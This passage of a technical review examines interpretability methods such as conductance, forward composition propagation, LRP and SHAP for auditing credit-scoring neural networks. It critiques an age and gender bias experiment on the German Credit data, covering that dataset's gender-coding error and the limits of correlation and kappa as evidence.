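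| Input | Through unit 0 | Through unit 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.128 | −0.012 |
| Male | 0.001 | −0.210 |
| Female | 0.000 | 0.055 |
| Third class | −0.019 | −0.116 |
| Boarded at Southampton | −0.004 | −0.052 |

Unit 0 represents age and little else, while unit 10 represents a mixture of sex and class. A credit auditor would want this kind of result, but it depends on the tutorial's baseline of zeros, which describes a newborn passenger who is neither male nor female and travels in no class. A more natural way to measure the effect of sex would be to compare each man with a woman whose other details are the same.

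Completeness also lets an auditor check the arithmetic. The average contributions of the 12 inputs and those of the 12 hidden units should each add up to the same change in output. In the tutorial, the sums are −0.73 and −0.70. The gap probably arises because the software estimates the integral from a limited number of points, 50 by default. An auditor can reduce the gap by using more points. *Integrated Decision Gradients*, a refinement cited in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026), concentrates the points where the model's decision changes.

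### How well conductance predicts the effect of removing a unit

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on a large image classifier. They scored filters, which are groups of hidden units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest scores, switched them off one at a time and recorded how far the score of the predicted label fell. Conductance correlated with this fall at 0.79, compared with 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation alone.

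A simpler score, the activation multiplied by the gradient, did better still, at 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this comparison skewed, because switching off one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. When they instead trained new classifiers on only the five highest-scoring filters, accuracy was 69% with filters chosen by conductance and 57% with filters chosen by activation times gradient. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes activation times gradient as prone to noise when calculated at a single point.

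Dhamdhere and colleagues found that switching off 3.7 high-conductance filters together was enough, on average, to change an image's predicted label. When they instead switched off the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the label changed for only 5 of the 100 images. Conductance can therefore find units that matter to a decision, at least in an image network. Whether it is as reliable in a credit network with a few dozen units remains to be tested.

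The experiment was limited to 100 images because the calculation required so much computation. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed most of that computation by proving that a unit's total conductance equals a simpler sum. At each step along the path, the software multiplies the output's response to the unit by the change in the unit's activation since the last step, then adds the products. This sum doesn't separate the features, so an auditor who wants to measure the contribution of age through a unit still needs the original formula, which takes little extra computation in a network with 20 inputs.

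Shrikumar and colleagues named their version Neuron Integrated Gradients. In Captum, the same name refers to a different score, which explains a unit's own activation rather than the model's output. The two scores can differ completely for a unit that responds strongly to age but has no effect on the decision, so an audit report should give the formula as well as the name.

### The two methods on the same network

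FCP's values for a hidden unit are closer to that second kind of score. They describe what feeds the unit, so they would stay the same if a lender disconnected it from the output, while its conductance would fall to zero. Conductance includes something like the influence in Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use, which a hidden unit's composition value leaves out. The two methods apply to the same question only at the output units.

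They can lead to different answers even in the FCP paper's example. The figures below use a baseline of (0, 0) and the value of each output before its sigmoid.

| Output | Feature | FCP composition value | Conductance, all hidden units together |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | x1 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| o1 | x2 | 0.96 | 0.093 |
| o2 | x1 | 0.53 | 0.042 |
| o2 | x2 | −0.47 | 0.003 |

For o1, the methods agree that x2 matters much more. For o2, FCP gives x2 a strong negative effect, while conductance gives it almost none. Lowering x2 from 0.8 to 0 changes the sum in o2 only from 0.045 to 0.044, which supports the conductance result.

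The two scores differ because h1 uses a sigmoid, so its activation would be 0.5 even if both inputs were zero. FCP multiplies by the full activation of 0.58, whereas conductance counts only the 0.08 that the inputs added. FCP therefore gives too much weight to the negative connection from h1 to o2. This one invented network doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in trained networks, but it is a good reason to calculate both scores.

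### Layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP

Grau and colleagues compare FCP with two better-known methods, which they use to score how much each input contributes to the final decision. They do not compare FCP with conductance.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the activation of the winning output. It divides this value among the units that fed the output, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats the process layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. For Marta, the "bad credit" output of 0.5 goes back to H1 and from there to the loan amount (0.6), age (−0.1), tenure (−0.1) and the constant (0.1). Each hidden unit receives only a single number, so LRP does not show which features make up that unit's share. LRP can also have trouble when large positive and negative contributions to a unit cancel out. Communications of the ACM's *Explaining AI Explainability*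 describes a variant by Vukadin that deals with this by normalising with absolute values, much as FCP does.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) compares the model's output with and without a given feature, for every possible subset of the other features, and takes a weighted average of the differences. To leave a feature out, the software usually fills in values from other applicants. With 20 features, there are more than 500,000 subsets to try for each one, so in practice the software estimates the result. SHAP works on any kind of model because it does not look inside it, but it attributes the decision only to inputs and, like an output audit, gives no information about hidden units.

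An LRP-based score can still rank hidden units by importance very well. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared one such score, RelP, with a form of integrated gradients on an 8-billion-parameter language model choosing between singular and plural verbs. With RelP, about 200 units were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and the method needed one backward pass through the network, while integrated gradients needed ten. This suggests that an auditor with a large network should not assume that conductance gives the best ranking, although a language model is very different from a credit classifier, and the form of integrated gradients tested changes the activations directly and is not identical to conductance.

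### Recent work on tables of data

More recent methods also send explanations forwards through a network. *Front-propagation Algorithm* (2024) builds a linear approximation of the network around one application, layer by layer, in a single pass. In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) split the internal state of a language model into parts, for example one for each input word, and carry the parts through all later layers. Unlike FCP's shares, these parts add up exactly to the original state at every layer. A version for credit networks would let an auditor measure how much of a unit's activation came from age, not only age's share relative to the other features. DePass was designed for transformers, the type of network behind language models, and tested on text.

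Researchers have used conductance on tabular data mainly in medicine, often in networks whose hidden units are named from the start. In *FR-BINN*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a network on gene activity in which hidden units stand for known biological pathways. They used conductance to list the five pathways that mattered most for chronic inflammatory diseases that tend to lead to cancer, and the five that mattered most for those that don't. They also ranked individual genes using integrated gradients and Shapley values, and the two top lists overlapped by more than 80%. This agreement supports the gene scores but doesn't test the conductance scores of the pathways.

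*Multitask knowledge-primed neural network for predicting missing metadata and host phenotype* (2024) applies conductance to data on human gut bacteria, training the network 20 times from different random starting weights to obtain stable scores. This works because the network has named units, so the same unit exists in every run. In an ordinary credit network, the unit that carries age in one run may be in a different position in the next, or several units may share its role. The paper also takes absolute values before averaging, which measures importance but discards the sign. A credit auditor needs the sign to tell whether age counted for or against an applicant.

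Another approach is to design the network so that its hidden features are readable. *XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites the activations as features, only some of which are active for any one case. It describes each feature with a rule that has 2.4 conditions on average, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these features. Even so, on one dataset a reader needed 19 rules on average to understand a single prediction. The lender would also have to adopt a new kind of model, so this approach is of little help with a classifier already in use.

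Hidden units in ordinary networks rarely correspond to one idea. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) searched TabPFN, a large network for tables of data, for units that respond to particular medical diagnoses. Most units were neither strongly nor selectively tied to any diagnosis, although a few came fairly close. One of them appeared to combine urgent cases, low blood oxygen and other signs of a chest injury after a transport accident. An auditor of a credit classifier should expect age to be mixed with other features in many units, as sex was with class in the Titanic network. The auditor should therefore add up age's contributions across the whole layer before judging them small.

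## The age and gender experiment on German Credit data

Grau and colleagues tested FCP on lending with the German Credit data, the same 1,000 consumer loans that Hurlin and colleagues used for their output tests. They trained neural networks with age and gender as inputs, then checked whether the composition values of those two features agreed with a pattern already reported for the data, in which older applicants get good ratings more often than younger ones, and men more often than women. They call this pattern the ground truth and took the agreement they found as confirmation that FCP works.

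Both checks used composition values from the output units. Neither one tests the values that FCP assigns to a hidden unit.

### The data and the networks

Each loan has 20 features, such as its length, its purpose and the borrower's savings, age and housing. The dataset has 700 loans labeled good and 300 labeled bad. Grau and colleagues trained on 80% of the loans and tested on the rest. Their networks had two hidden layers, the first with twice as many units as features and the second with as many units as features. They report an accuracy of 78.5%, a useful but modest improvement over the 70% that would come from rating every loan good.

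They repeated the experiment with four activation functions: the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent, leaky ReLU and ELU (the exponential linear unit). The hyperbolic tangent is similar to the sigmoid but ranges from −1 to 1. Leaky ReLU and ELU are variants of ReLU that give nonzero outputs for negative sums. Leaky ReLU multiplies a negative sum by a small constant, while ELU's output approaches a fixed lower limit as the sum becomes more negative.

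### The age test

FCP gives age one composition value in the "good credit" output and another in the "bad credit" output. Grau and colleagues reasoned that if the network favours older applicants, the first value should rise with age and the second should fall. They measured this with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 or −1 when two quantities lie exactly on a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

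| Activation function | Good credit | Bad credit |
|---|---|---|
| ELU | 0.712 | −0.911 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.659 | −0.832 |
| Sigmoid | 0.951 | −0.951 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.753 | −0.879 |

All eight correlations have the expected sign, and most are strong. According to the plot captions, the good-credit figures cover every applicant the network rated good, and the bad-credit figures cover every applicant it rated bad. This apparently includes the training loans, since only the gender captions refer to test data.

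Each correlation therefore compares people who received the same rating. Among them, age's share in the output changes steadily with age, but this doesn't show whether a different age would have changed anyone's rating. Some of the correlation also arises because the FCP formula multiplies by the applicant's age input, as the comparison between Marta and the 50-year-old showed.

### The gender test

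Gender has only two categories in these data, so Grau and colleagues used a different check. For each test applicant, they predicted whichever class had the larger composition value for gender. For example, values of 0.10 in the "good credit" output and −0.05 in the "bad credit" output would give a prediction of good credit. They then measured how well these predictions agreed with the network's own using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

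Kappa was 0.49 with ELU, 0.40 with Leaky ReLU, 0.38 with the hyperbolic tangent and 0.09 with the sigmoid. Grau and colleagues did not expect perfect agreement, because the network uses all the features while the prediction from composition values uses only one. They concluded that the values can capture the bias patterns in the data. With about 200 test applicants, the differences among the first three figures could easily be due to chance.

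In the sigmoid network, the predictions from composition values matched gender exactly, with every man rated good and every woman rated bad. Grau and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the other features, which partly balance the decisions, and they maintain that the network still favours men.

A kappa of 0.09 is very weak support for that last point. Because the composition-based prediction was identical to gender here, kappa measures how closely the network's decisions followed gender. Under the usual gender label, a model that rated all 1,000 loans correctly would agree with a rule that rates every man good and every woman bad on 608 of them. Chance would produce 576 agreements, so the perfect model's kappa would be 0.08. The sigmoid network's kappa is therefore about what the difference in repayment records between men and women would produce on its own, and it is hard to distinguish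 from zero in a test set this small.

FCP therefore separated the genders most cleanly in the network whose decisions followed gender least. Part of the reason is that its predictions depend only on which of the two values is larger, not on how much larger it is.

### Comparison with LRP and SHAP

Grau and colleagues also trained a network with ordinary ReLU units, scored its inputs with FCP, LRP and SHAP, and averaged the absolute scores over all applicants. The three methods use different scales, so only the order of the features is comparable. All three ranked gender above age, as did two earlier methods for measuring bias that some of the same researchers had helped develop. Grau and colleagues concluded that the network relied more on gender than on age, and that the agreement between methods confirms FCP's reliability.

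The agreement between LRP, SHAP and FCP covers the order of just two features. LRP and SHAP would both match FCP's order one time in four if their orders were random. The comparison also uses absolute values, which remove the sign, so it cannot confirm which gender or age group the network favours.

The feature-removal test on eight other datasets is better evidence, because it measures how the networks respond to changed inputs. The datasets ranged from 194 to 200,000 cases and from 2 to 1,000 classes, and Grau and colleagues repeated the procedure 20 times. Performance fell more slowly on datasets with many features, which they attribute to redundancy, since losing one feature does little harm when others carry the same information. None of the eight datasets concerns loan decisions, so the test can't show how much the German Credit networks relied on age or gender.

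### Whether the ground truth was known

To check whether an explanation of a network is correct, a researcher must know what the network does. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "ground truth". One is the process that generated the data, including the features responsible for the outcome. The other is the set of features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationships. Tests of explanation methods usually need the second.

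The "ground truth" in the credit experiment is an association between group and outcome in the records. This association doesn't establish what caused the outcomes, and a network trained on the records can reproduce it without using age or gender. In an example from Grau and colleagues, a network might reject a woman because she is a woman or because she has a large debt with the bank. If women in the data had more debt, a network that looked only at debt would still give them worse ratings on average. The ground truth would be the same for this network as for one that used gender, but a correct gender score would be zero for the first and substantial for the second.

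A network can also ignore a feature that its designers expected it to use. In the *AttributionLab* (2023) experiments, researchers controlled which features carried the answer. A trained image network reached 100% accuracy using only the designed features in the corner of the picture and ignored those in the centre, which were equally part of the intended ground truth. An explanation that gave the central features no credit would have described the network correctly, even though it would have seemed wrong to someone who knew only how the data was designed.

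Different models trained on the German Credit data may also treat age differently. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) fitted a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and calculated how each age group would fare if the model treated its members as belonging to another group. The forest gave a good rating to 68% of applicants under about 38. This rose to 75% when it treated them as being between 38 and 56, but only to 70% when it treated them as older than that. The forest therefore seems to rate middle-aged applicants slightly higher, and its ratings don't keep rising with age. It is unknown whether the FCP networks did the same, and a linear correlation is badly suited to detecting such a pattern.

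A flip test on each applicant would have been a much more direct check. The networks received both age and gender, so the test would have shown how much each feature changed the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's true importance in much the same way, as the model's output for the original case minus its output after an intervention on that feature. Comparing composition values with the flip test results would have checked FCP against the networks' actual behaviour.

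### The error in the gender label

The gender result has a further problem, the coding error that also undermines the German results of Hurlin and colleagues. The only information about sex is in a field that combines it with marital status. Most researchers decode that field with the documentation in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), which is wrong. The corrected version that the UCI Machine Learning Repository published in November 2019 gives the codes different meanings:

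| Code | Meaning in the 1994 documentation | Corrected meaning | Loans | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divorced or separated man | Divorced or separated man | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | Divorced, separated or married woman | Woman who is not single, or single man | 310 | 109 |
| 3 | Single man | Married or widowed man | 548 | 146 |
| 4 | Married or widowed man | Single woman | 92 | 25 |

The 1994 documentation also lists a code for single women, but no loan has it. Researchers who rely on that documentation therefore count the 310 people with code 2 as women and the other 690 as men. But the 310 include an unknown number of single men, and the 690 include 92 single women.

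This matters for the pattern that Grau and colleagues treated as known. Under the usual label, 35% of the women's loans and 28% of the men's were bad. But single women, the only group that certainly consists of women, had a bad rate of 27%, almost the same as married and widowed men. The higher rate in code 2 could come from its women, its single men or both. The 92 single women are too few to show that women and men repaid equally well, but the records give no sound basis for saying that women did worse.

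The mistake does less harm to the test of FCP's arithmetic than to the conclusions about people. The network received a two-valued input, and researchers can still check whether FCP describes that input's role correctly, whatever the input is called. The mistake also doesn't affect the two kappa calculations, including the 0.08 for a perfect model. But Grau and colleagues conclude that male applicants are more likely to receive good credit, and that this aligns with the ground truth. Neither claim follows, because the input they call gender actually separates non-single women and single men from non-single men and single women.

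The correction had been available for two years when they first released their paper in December 2021, but many others have overlooked it too. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of fairness research data, found German Credit among the three most popular datasets and calls any experiment that extracts sex from it "noisy at best". Its advice has had limited effect. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) still reports 690 men and 310 women and describes the women as disadvantaged, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still sorts the old marital-status codes into male and female.

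A simple mistake with this label can reverse a result. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* reports that a logistic regression gave 72% of women a good rating, and that only 64% of them would have got one if they had been men, which suggests possible bias against men. But a logistic regression that includes gender normally reproduces each group's average outcome in the data used to fit it. Under the usual coding, 65% of women and 72% of men have good ratings in the data. The paper has these figures the other way round, so its two gender labels are probably swapped. If so, the model favoured the people labelled as men, which is the pattern Grau and colleagues expected.

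### Old loans and an unusual sample

The age column doesn't have this coding problem. It gives the borrower's age in years, so the age test is at least about age. The test is still only weakly connected to modern lending, because the loans date from 1973 to 1975 and come from a regional bank in southern Germany.

The sample also contains only people who got a loan. The bank had already judged all of them creditworthy, and the good or bad label records whether they kept to the contract. When Grau and colleagues write about applicants "receiving" good or bad credit, they are describing a network's prediction of repayment. The network could not learn how the bank treated older and younger people when deciding whether to lend to them, because the data include no refusals.

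Bad loans are also heavily overrepresented. They make up 30% of the sample, but *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* (Szepannek and Lübke, 2021) reports that the original sources give a real figure of around 5%. If the extra bad loans were selected at random, restoring the 5% rate would lower the bad rate from 35% to about 6.2% for the group that researchers call women, and from 28% to about 4.5% for the group they call men. The gap would shrink from 7.5 percentage points to less than 2. An approval gap measured on this sample therefore can't be used as an estimate of the gap a bank would have seen among its customers.

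Other coding errors affect anyone who wants to interpret hidden units. Szepannek and Lübke found that 11 of the 20 features needed correction. For example, the codes for "yes" and "no" are reversed in the foreign worker feature, so foreign workers appear to make up 96.3% of borrowers when the true figure is 3.7%. Such a mistake doesn't change a network's predictions or FCP's numbers, but it does change what they mean. If an auditor found a hidden unit that seems to respond to foreign workers, it would actually respond to Germans. For this reason, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists interpretability analyses of the uncorrected data as invalid.

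*Representation Fidelity* (2026) uses the data to study how well records match people's descriptions of themselves, and argues that the old loans and the oversampling matter less for that purpose than for credit scoring. The same reasoning partly defends FCP as a mathematical method, because a method can be correct on artificial or outdated data. But to show this, the researcher has to know the right answer for the network, and these data don't supply it.

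### Testing FCP with a planted bias

Because the label was unsound, Szepannek and Lübke deleted the field and invented a gender for every borrower. They assigned people with the two riskiest types of checking-account status to one gender and everyone else to the other. They then reassigned randomly chosen people, varying the share from none to half, to weaken the link between gender and account status by a known amount. They didn't give their model the invented gender, but its decisions differed strongly between the two groups when the link was strong and hardly at all when it was weak.

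That design controls the data, but a test of FCP would also need to establish what the network learned. A researcher could assign each borrower a gender by coin toss, then relabel some of one group's good loans as bad. No other feature would carry information about the assigned gender, so a network could only learn the penalty by using the gender input. A flip test would measure how much of the penalty it had learned. The researcher could train networks with penalties of different sizes, including zero, and check whether gender's composition values rise and fall with the measured effect.

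In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) used this general approach, modifying datasets so that they knew which features the explanations should identify. They found several deficiencies in three popular methods for explaining predictions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found significant limitations in nine more, using artificial images, tables and time series. FCP might do better, but these results are a good reason not to assume so.

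To check hidden units, the researcher could also set some weights by hand, so that one unit carries age to the output, another carries only savings and a third combines the two in known proportions. The researcher could then compare FCP's values for each unit with the correct ones. *AttributionLab* uses hand-built networks for the same kind of sanity check, and warns that results from them alone might be biased. Failing such a test would be strong evidence against a method, but passing it would not show how well the method performs on trained networks.

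Grau and colleagues propose a related experiment that would add a training penalty to discourage large composition values for protected features, then compare the attribution scores of networks trained with and without the penalty. The comparison should include a flip test, because otherwise a network that had only learned to produce low scores would look the same as one that had stopped using age.

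Planting a bias could also make the test blind. In the German Credit experiment, the researchers knew to look for age and gender, and which direction to expect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that common explanation methods depend on this kind of knowledge. Its example is a medical image model that relies on a hospital tag in the picture, which a tester can confirm only after thinking of hospital tags. In a blind test, one researcher could plant the bias in any of the 20 features, or in none, and another would have to find it from the composition values. The result would show whether FCP can help an auditor who doesn't know the answer in advance.

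## What the internal scores and correlations measure

Grau and colleagues' case for FCP on the German Credit data rests on two statistics, Pearson's correlation for age and Cohen's kappa for gender. The calculations below test these statistics by applying the published formulas to invented networks small enough to work out by hand, so that the role of every feature is known. None of these calculations comes from the FCP paper.

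### Pearson's correlation and the weight on age

Pearson's correlation between two quantities x and y is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

In the age test, x is an applicant's age, y is the composition value of age in an output, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The numerator is positive if older applicants tend to have higher composition values. The denominator removes the units, so multiplying every composition value by 100 would leave r unchanged. This makes r useful for comparing quantities on different scales, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

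Suppose an output equals 1 + w × age, where w is the weight on age and the other features always contribute 1. By the FCP formula, the composition value of age is w × age / (w × age + 1). These are the results for three applicants with scaled ages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Weight on age | Composition values | Correlation with age | Rise in output from youngest to oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001, 0.005, 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.008 |
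| 1 | 0.091, 0.333, 0.474 | 0.988 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.500, 0.833, 0.900 | 0.933 | 8 |

The network that barely uses age has the highest correlation, and the one that uses it most has the lowest. A composition value is a share and cannot exceed 1, so age's share levels off as age becomes more important. The points then bend away from a straight line, which lowers the correlation. The strong correlations in the German Credit experiment could therefore occur whether age has a large effect or a tiny one.

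The correlation gives the right direction in all three networks, but only because the other features contribute the same amount for everyone. Suppose the weight on age is 1 and the other features contribute 0.1 for the youngest applicant, 1 for the middle one and 3 for the oldest. The composition values are then 0.50, 0.33 and 0.23, and their correlation with age is −0.99, even though making any of these applicants older would raise the output. The composition values are all positive, so their sign is a better guide to direction here than the correlation.

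Something like this could easily happen in real lending data, because older people tend to have longer records. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) reports that time in employment, time at the current residence and type of housing are strongly associated with age in the German Credit data.

To judge strength, an auditor could start with the average size of the composition values or with the slope, which is how much the composition value rises per unit of scaled age. The slope is about 0.01 in the first network and 0.48 in the second. Both measures describe shares, so doubling every weight in the network would double the effect of age on the output without changing its share. A flip test measures the effect itself.

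### Cohen's kappa and approval rates

Cohen's kappa measures how often two sets of predictions agree, after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two sets of decisions would be expected to match if they were unrelated but each kept its overall approval rate. In the gender test, one set is the network's decisions and the other is the predictions of the rule that picks the class with the larger composition value for gender.

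Suppose the rule approves every man and no women, as it did in the sigmoid network, and the network decides as follows:

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 140 men | 120 | 20 |
| 60 women | 40 | 20 |

The rule and the network agree on the 120 approved men and the 20 refused women, which is 140 of 200 applicants, or 0.70. The rule approves 70% of applicants and the network 80%, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21.

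This calculation doesn't require access to the network's internals. When the rule is identical to gender, the numerator of kappa is always twice the share of men, times the share of women, times the gap in approval rates. Here that is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.08. An auditor who had the same table but examined only outputs would report that the network approved 86% of men and 67% of women, with a chi-squared p-value of about 0.002. Those figures are easier to interpret than a kappa of 0.21.

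Like a comparison of approval rates, kappa can also fail to detect that a network uses group membership. If the network approved 112 of the men and 48 of the women, both rates would be 80% and kappa would be 0, even under masked use, where a lender uses group membership but approves equal shares of each group.

Kappa is also below 1 when decisions are divided by gender as much as possible. If the network still refused 40 people and all of them were women, kappa would be only 0.74, because the rule refuses 60 people.

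In the other three German Credit networks, the rule did not match gender exactly, so kappa carried some information from inside the network. That information can be misleading too. Consider a network with two outputs and no hidden units, in which the gender input is 1 for one group and 2 for the other:

- good credit = savings − 0.1 × gender
- bad credit = debt − 0.1 × gender

Gender lowers both outputs by the same amount, so it never affects which is larger. For example, if an applicant from the first group has savings of 0.9 and debt of 0.4, the network outputs 0.8 for good credit and 0.3 for bad, so it approves her. Gender's composition value is −0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = −0.10 in "good credit" and −0.1 / (0.4 + 0.1) = −0.20 in "bad credit". The first is larger, so the rule also predicts good credit.

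The same thing happens for every applicant without a tie, because gender's negative share is closest to zero in whichever output has the larger contribution from savings or debt. Kappa is therefore 1, its highest possible value, even though gender never changes a decision. If both weights on gender were +0.1 instead, the decisions would be the same, but the rule would contradict all of them.

### How the coding of gender changes its score

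The number used to encode gender affects the FCP result. If one group is coded as 0, its members get a composition value of 0 for gender in every unit. The formula multiplies each weight by the size of the input, so gender contributes nothing to the first hidden layer for these members, and later layers only combine the contributions from earlier ones.

Suppose a "good credit" output is 1 for men and 0.5 for women who are otherwise identical, and the other features contribute 1. A lender can write this network in several ways by adjusting the weight and the constant:

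| Code for men | Code for women | Output | Gender's value for men | Gender's value for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 × gender | 0 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 × gender | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 − 0.25 + 0.25 × gender | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All three versions produce the same output for every applicant. But in the first, gender seems to count against women and have no effect on men, while in the second it seems to help men and have no effect on women. The third is the most misleading, because gender appears to count in a woman's favour. FCP leaves out the minus sign on her input and assigns no share to the constant.

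The zero code causes a problem for the kappa test. Gender's composition value is 0 in both outputs for everyone coded 0, so the software has to break a tie between the two classes. If it always chooses the same class, the whole group gets the same prediction regardless of what the network learned. This could account for half of the perfect split between men and women in the sigmoid network.

We don't know whether it did. *Forward Composition Propagation algorithm*, the README for Grau, Nápoles and colleagues' public code, explains how to run forward composition propagation (FCP) but doesn't state how they coded gender. An auditor who uses FCP should record the coding and repeat the calculation with the codes reversed, adjusting the weights and constants so that the outputs stay the same.

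The scaling of age matters for the same reason. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the youngest applicant always gets a composition value of 0. If the lender instead centres age on its average, three applicants might have scaled ages of −1, 0 and 1. An output of 1 + age then gives them composition values of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The correlation between these values and age is 0, even though the output rises with age from 0 to 2.

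Conductance handles these cases better if the auditor chooses a meaningful baseline. When each woman's baseline is an otherwise identical man, gender contributes −0.5 under all three codings.

### Credit for a feature the network ignores

FCP can also give a large share to a feature that has no effect on the output. Suppose a network has two inputs, savings and age, neither of them negative, and three hidden units:

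- h1 = ReLU(savings − age)
- h2 = ReLU(age − savings)
- h3 = ReLU(age)

The output is h1 − h2 + h3. Since h1 − h2 always equals savings minus age, and h3 equals age, the output equals savings, and a flip test on age would never change it.

For an applicant with savings of 2 and an age of 1, FCP gives these values:

| Unit | Activation | Raw value of savings | Raw value of age | Composition vector |
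|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | (0.67, −0.33) |
| h2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | (−0.67, 0.33) |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Output | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | (0.5, 0.5) |

FCP gives age half of the output. This is wrong because FCP converts raw values to shares at every layer. Age lowers h1 by 1 and raises h3 by 1, and these effects should cancel. But h1 also contains savings, so FCP shrinks age's −1 to −0.33. Age is the only feature in h3, so it keeps its full value of 1 there. In this example, converting to shares only at the output would give the correct answer of (1, 0).

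A network with a single hidden unit equal to savings would also get (1, 0), even though it returns the same output for every applicant. The difficulty behind Theorem 1 appears here in another form, because an internal score can depend on how a network calculates its output as well as on the output itself.

The error can be larger than a half. When savings are 1 and age is 2, FCP attributes 0.8 of the output to age. The network would also easily pass the age test. If savings stay at 1 and age is 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, the composition values are 0.14, 0.50 and 0.82, and their correlation with age is 0.999. A correlation as strong as any in the German Credit experiment can therefore come from a network whose decisions don't depend on age.

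For the applicant with savings of 2 and an age of 1, age has a conductance of −1 through h1 and +1 through h3, measured from a baseline of zero. These correctly sum to 0, but an auditor who looked only at h1, or who averaged absolute values, would still conclude that age matters.

Dhamdhere and colleagues show that a hidden unit has zero conductance if varying it does not change the prediction. That guarantee doesn't apply to h1, which does affect the prediction.

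Correlating summed conductance with age also fails to show how much the network relies on age. In the network where the output is 1 + w × age, age's conductance from a baseline of zero is w × age, so its correlation with age is exactly 1 for any positive w. The size of the conductance has a clear meaning because it is in the same units as the output. For the oldest applicant, it is 0.009 if w is 0.01 and 0.9 if w is 1, so an auditor should report these amounts alongside any correlation.

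### Sampling error and multiple testing

An auditor working with real applicants also has to account for sampling error. Grau and colleagues give each kappa as a single figure with no margin of error. For the invented table of 200 applicants above, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.38 around the kappa of 0.21.

This margin describes only how much kappa might change if the same network were tested on another 200 applicants from the same population. It doesn't cover how kappa might change if the lender retrained the network, so even a very precise estimate from thousands of applicants applies only to the network tested.

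An auditor who searches the hidden layers for units related to age can also get false alarms. With 20 inputs, the design that Grau and colleagues used has 60 hidden units. If none of them were related to age, testing each one at the 5% level would still flag three on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 60 units, each p-value must be below about 0.0008. For 200 applicants, this raises the smallest significant correlation from about 0.14 to about 0.23. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged units. With either method, the auditor should measure the chosen units' correlations again on a new set of applicants, because the highest of 60 correlations is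 probably high partly by luck.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration of this problem, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple tests found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

The paper deliberately repeats the mistake on BERT, a language model, after replacing all of its weights with random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several summary measures of the model's activations correlated significantly with whether a sentence was positive or negative, although the model had learned nothing. According to the paper, a correction for multiple tests should remove these weak correlations.

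It describes other cases as harder, because an effect can be well above chance yet no larger than the same method would find in a random network. It therefore recommends comparing the trained network with a randomly weighted network of the same design.

The age test is hard to interpret without comparing the result to that of an untrained network. In the one-output example, any nonzero weight between −1 and 1 gives a correlation of at least 0.988 in size, so an untrained network would produce a similarly strong correlation. Correcting for multiple tests would not help, because the correlation is real and results from FCP multiplying by age. The sign is more informative than the size, since a random weight would have the wrong sign about half the time.

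### Retraining the network

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and each training run starts from random weights. Two runs on the same data can produce networks that are almost equally accurate but treat individual applicants differently. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) measured these differences on the German Credit data in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. They trained 500 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then repeatedly drew 24 of them and compared every pair in each draw.

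On average, 57% of the test applicants got conflicting decisions from at least one pair of networks. This figure rises with the number of networks compared, so a typical pair disagreed about fewer applicants. For the larger set of Taiwanese credit-card clients, the figure was only 8%. Even when the networks started from the same weights and their training data differed by a single loan, 26% of the German applicants got conflicting decisions.

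The explanations differed too. Black and colleagues scored each feature by its gradient. For the same applicant, the five most important features in two German Credit networks overlapped by an average of 27%, or between one and two features. That was only slightly more than the 20% overlap between two different applicants in the same network. Some features had opposite signs in different networks, counting for the applicant in one and against her in another.

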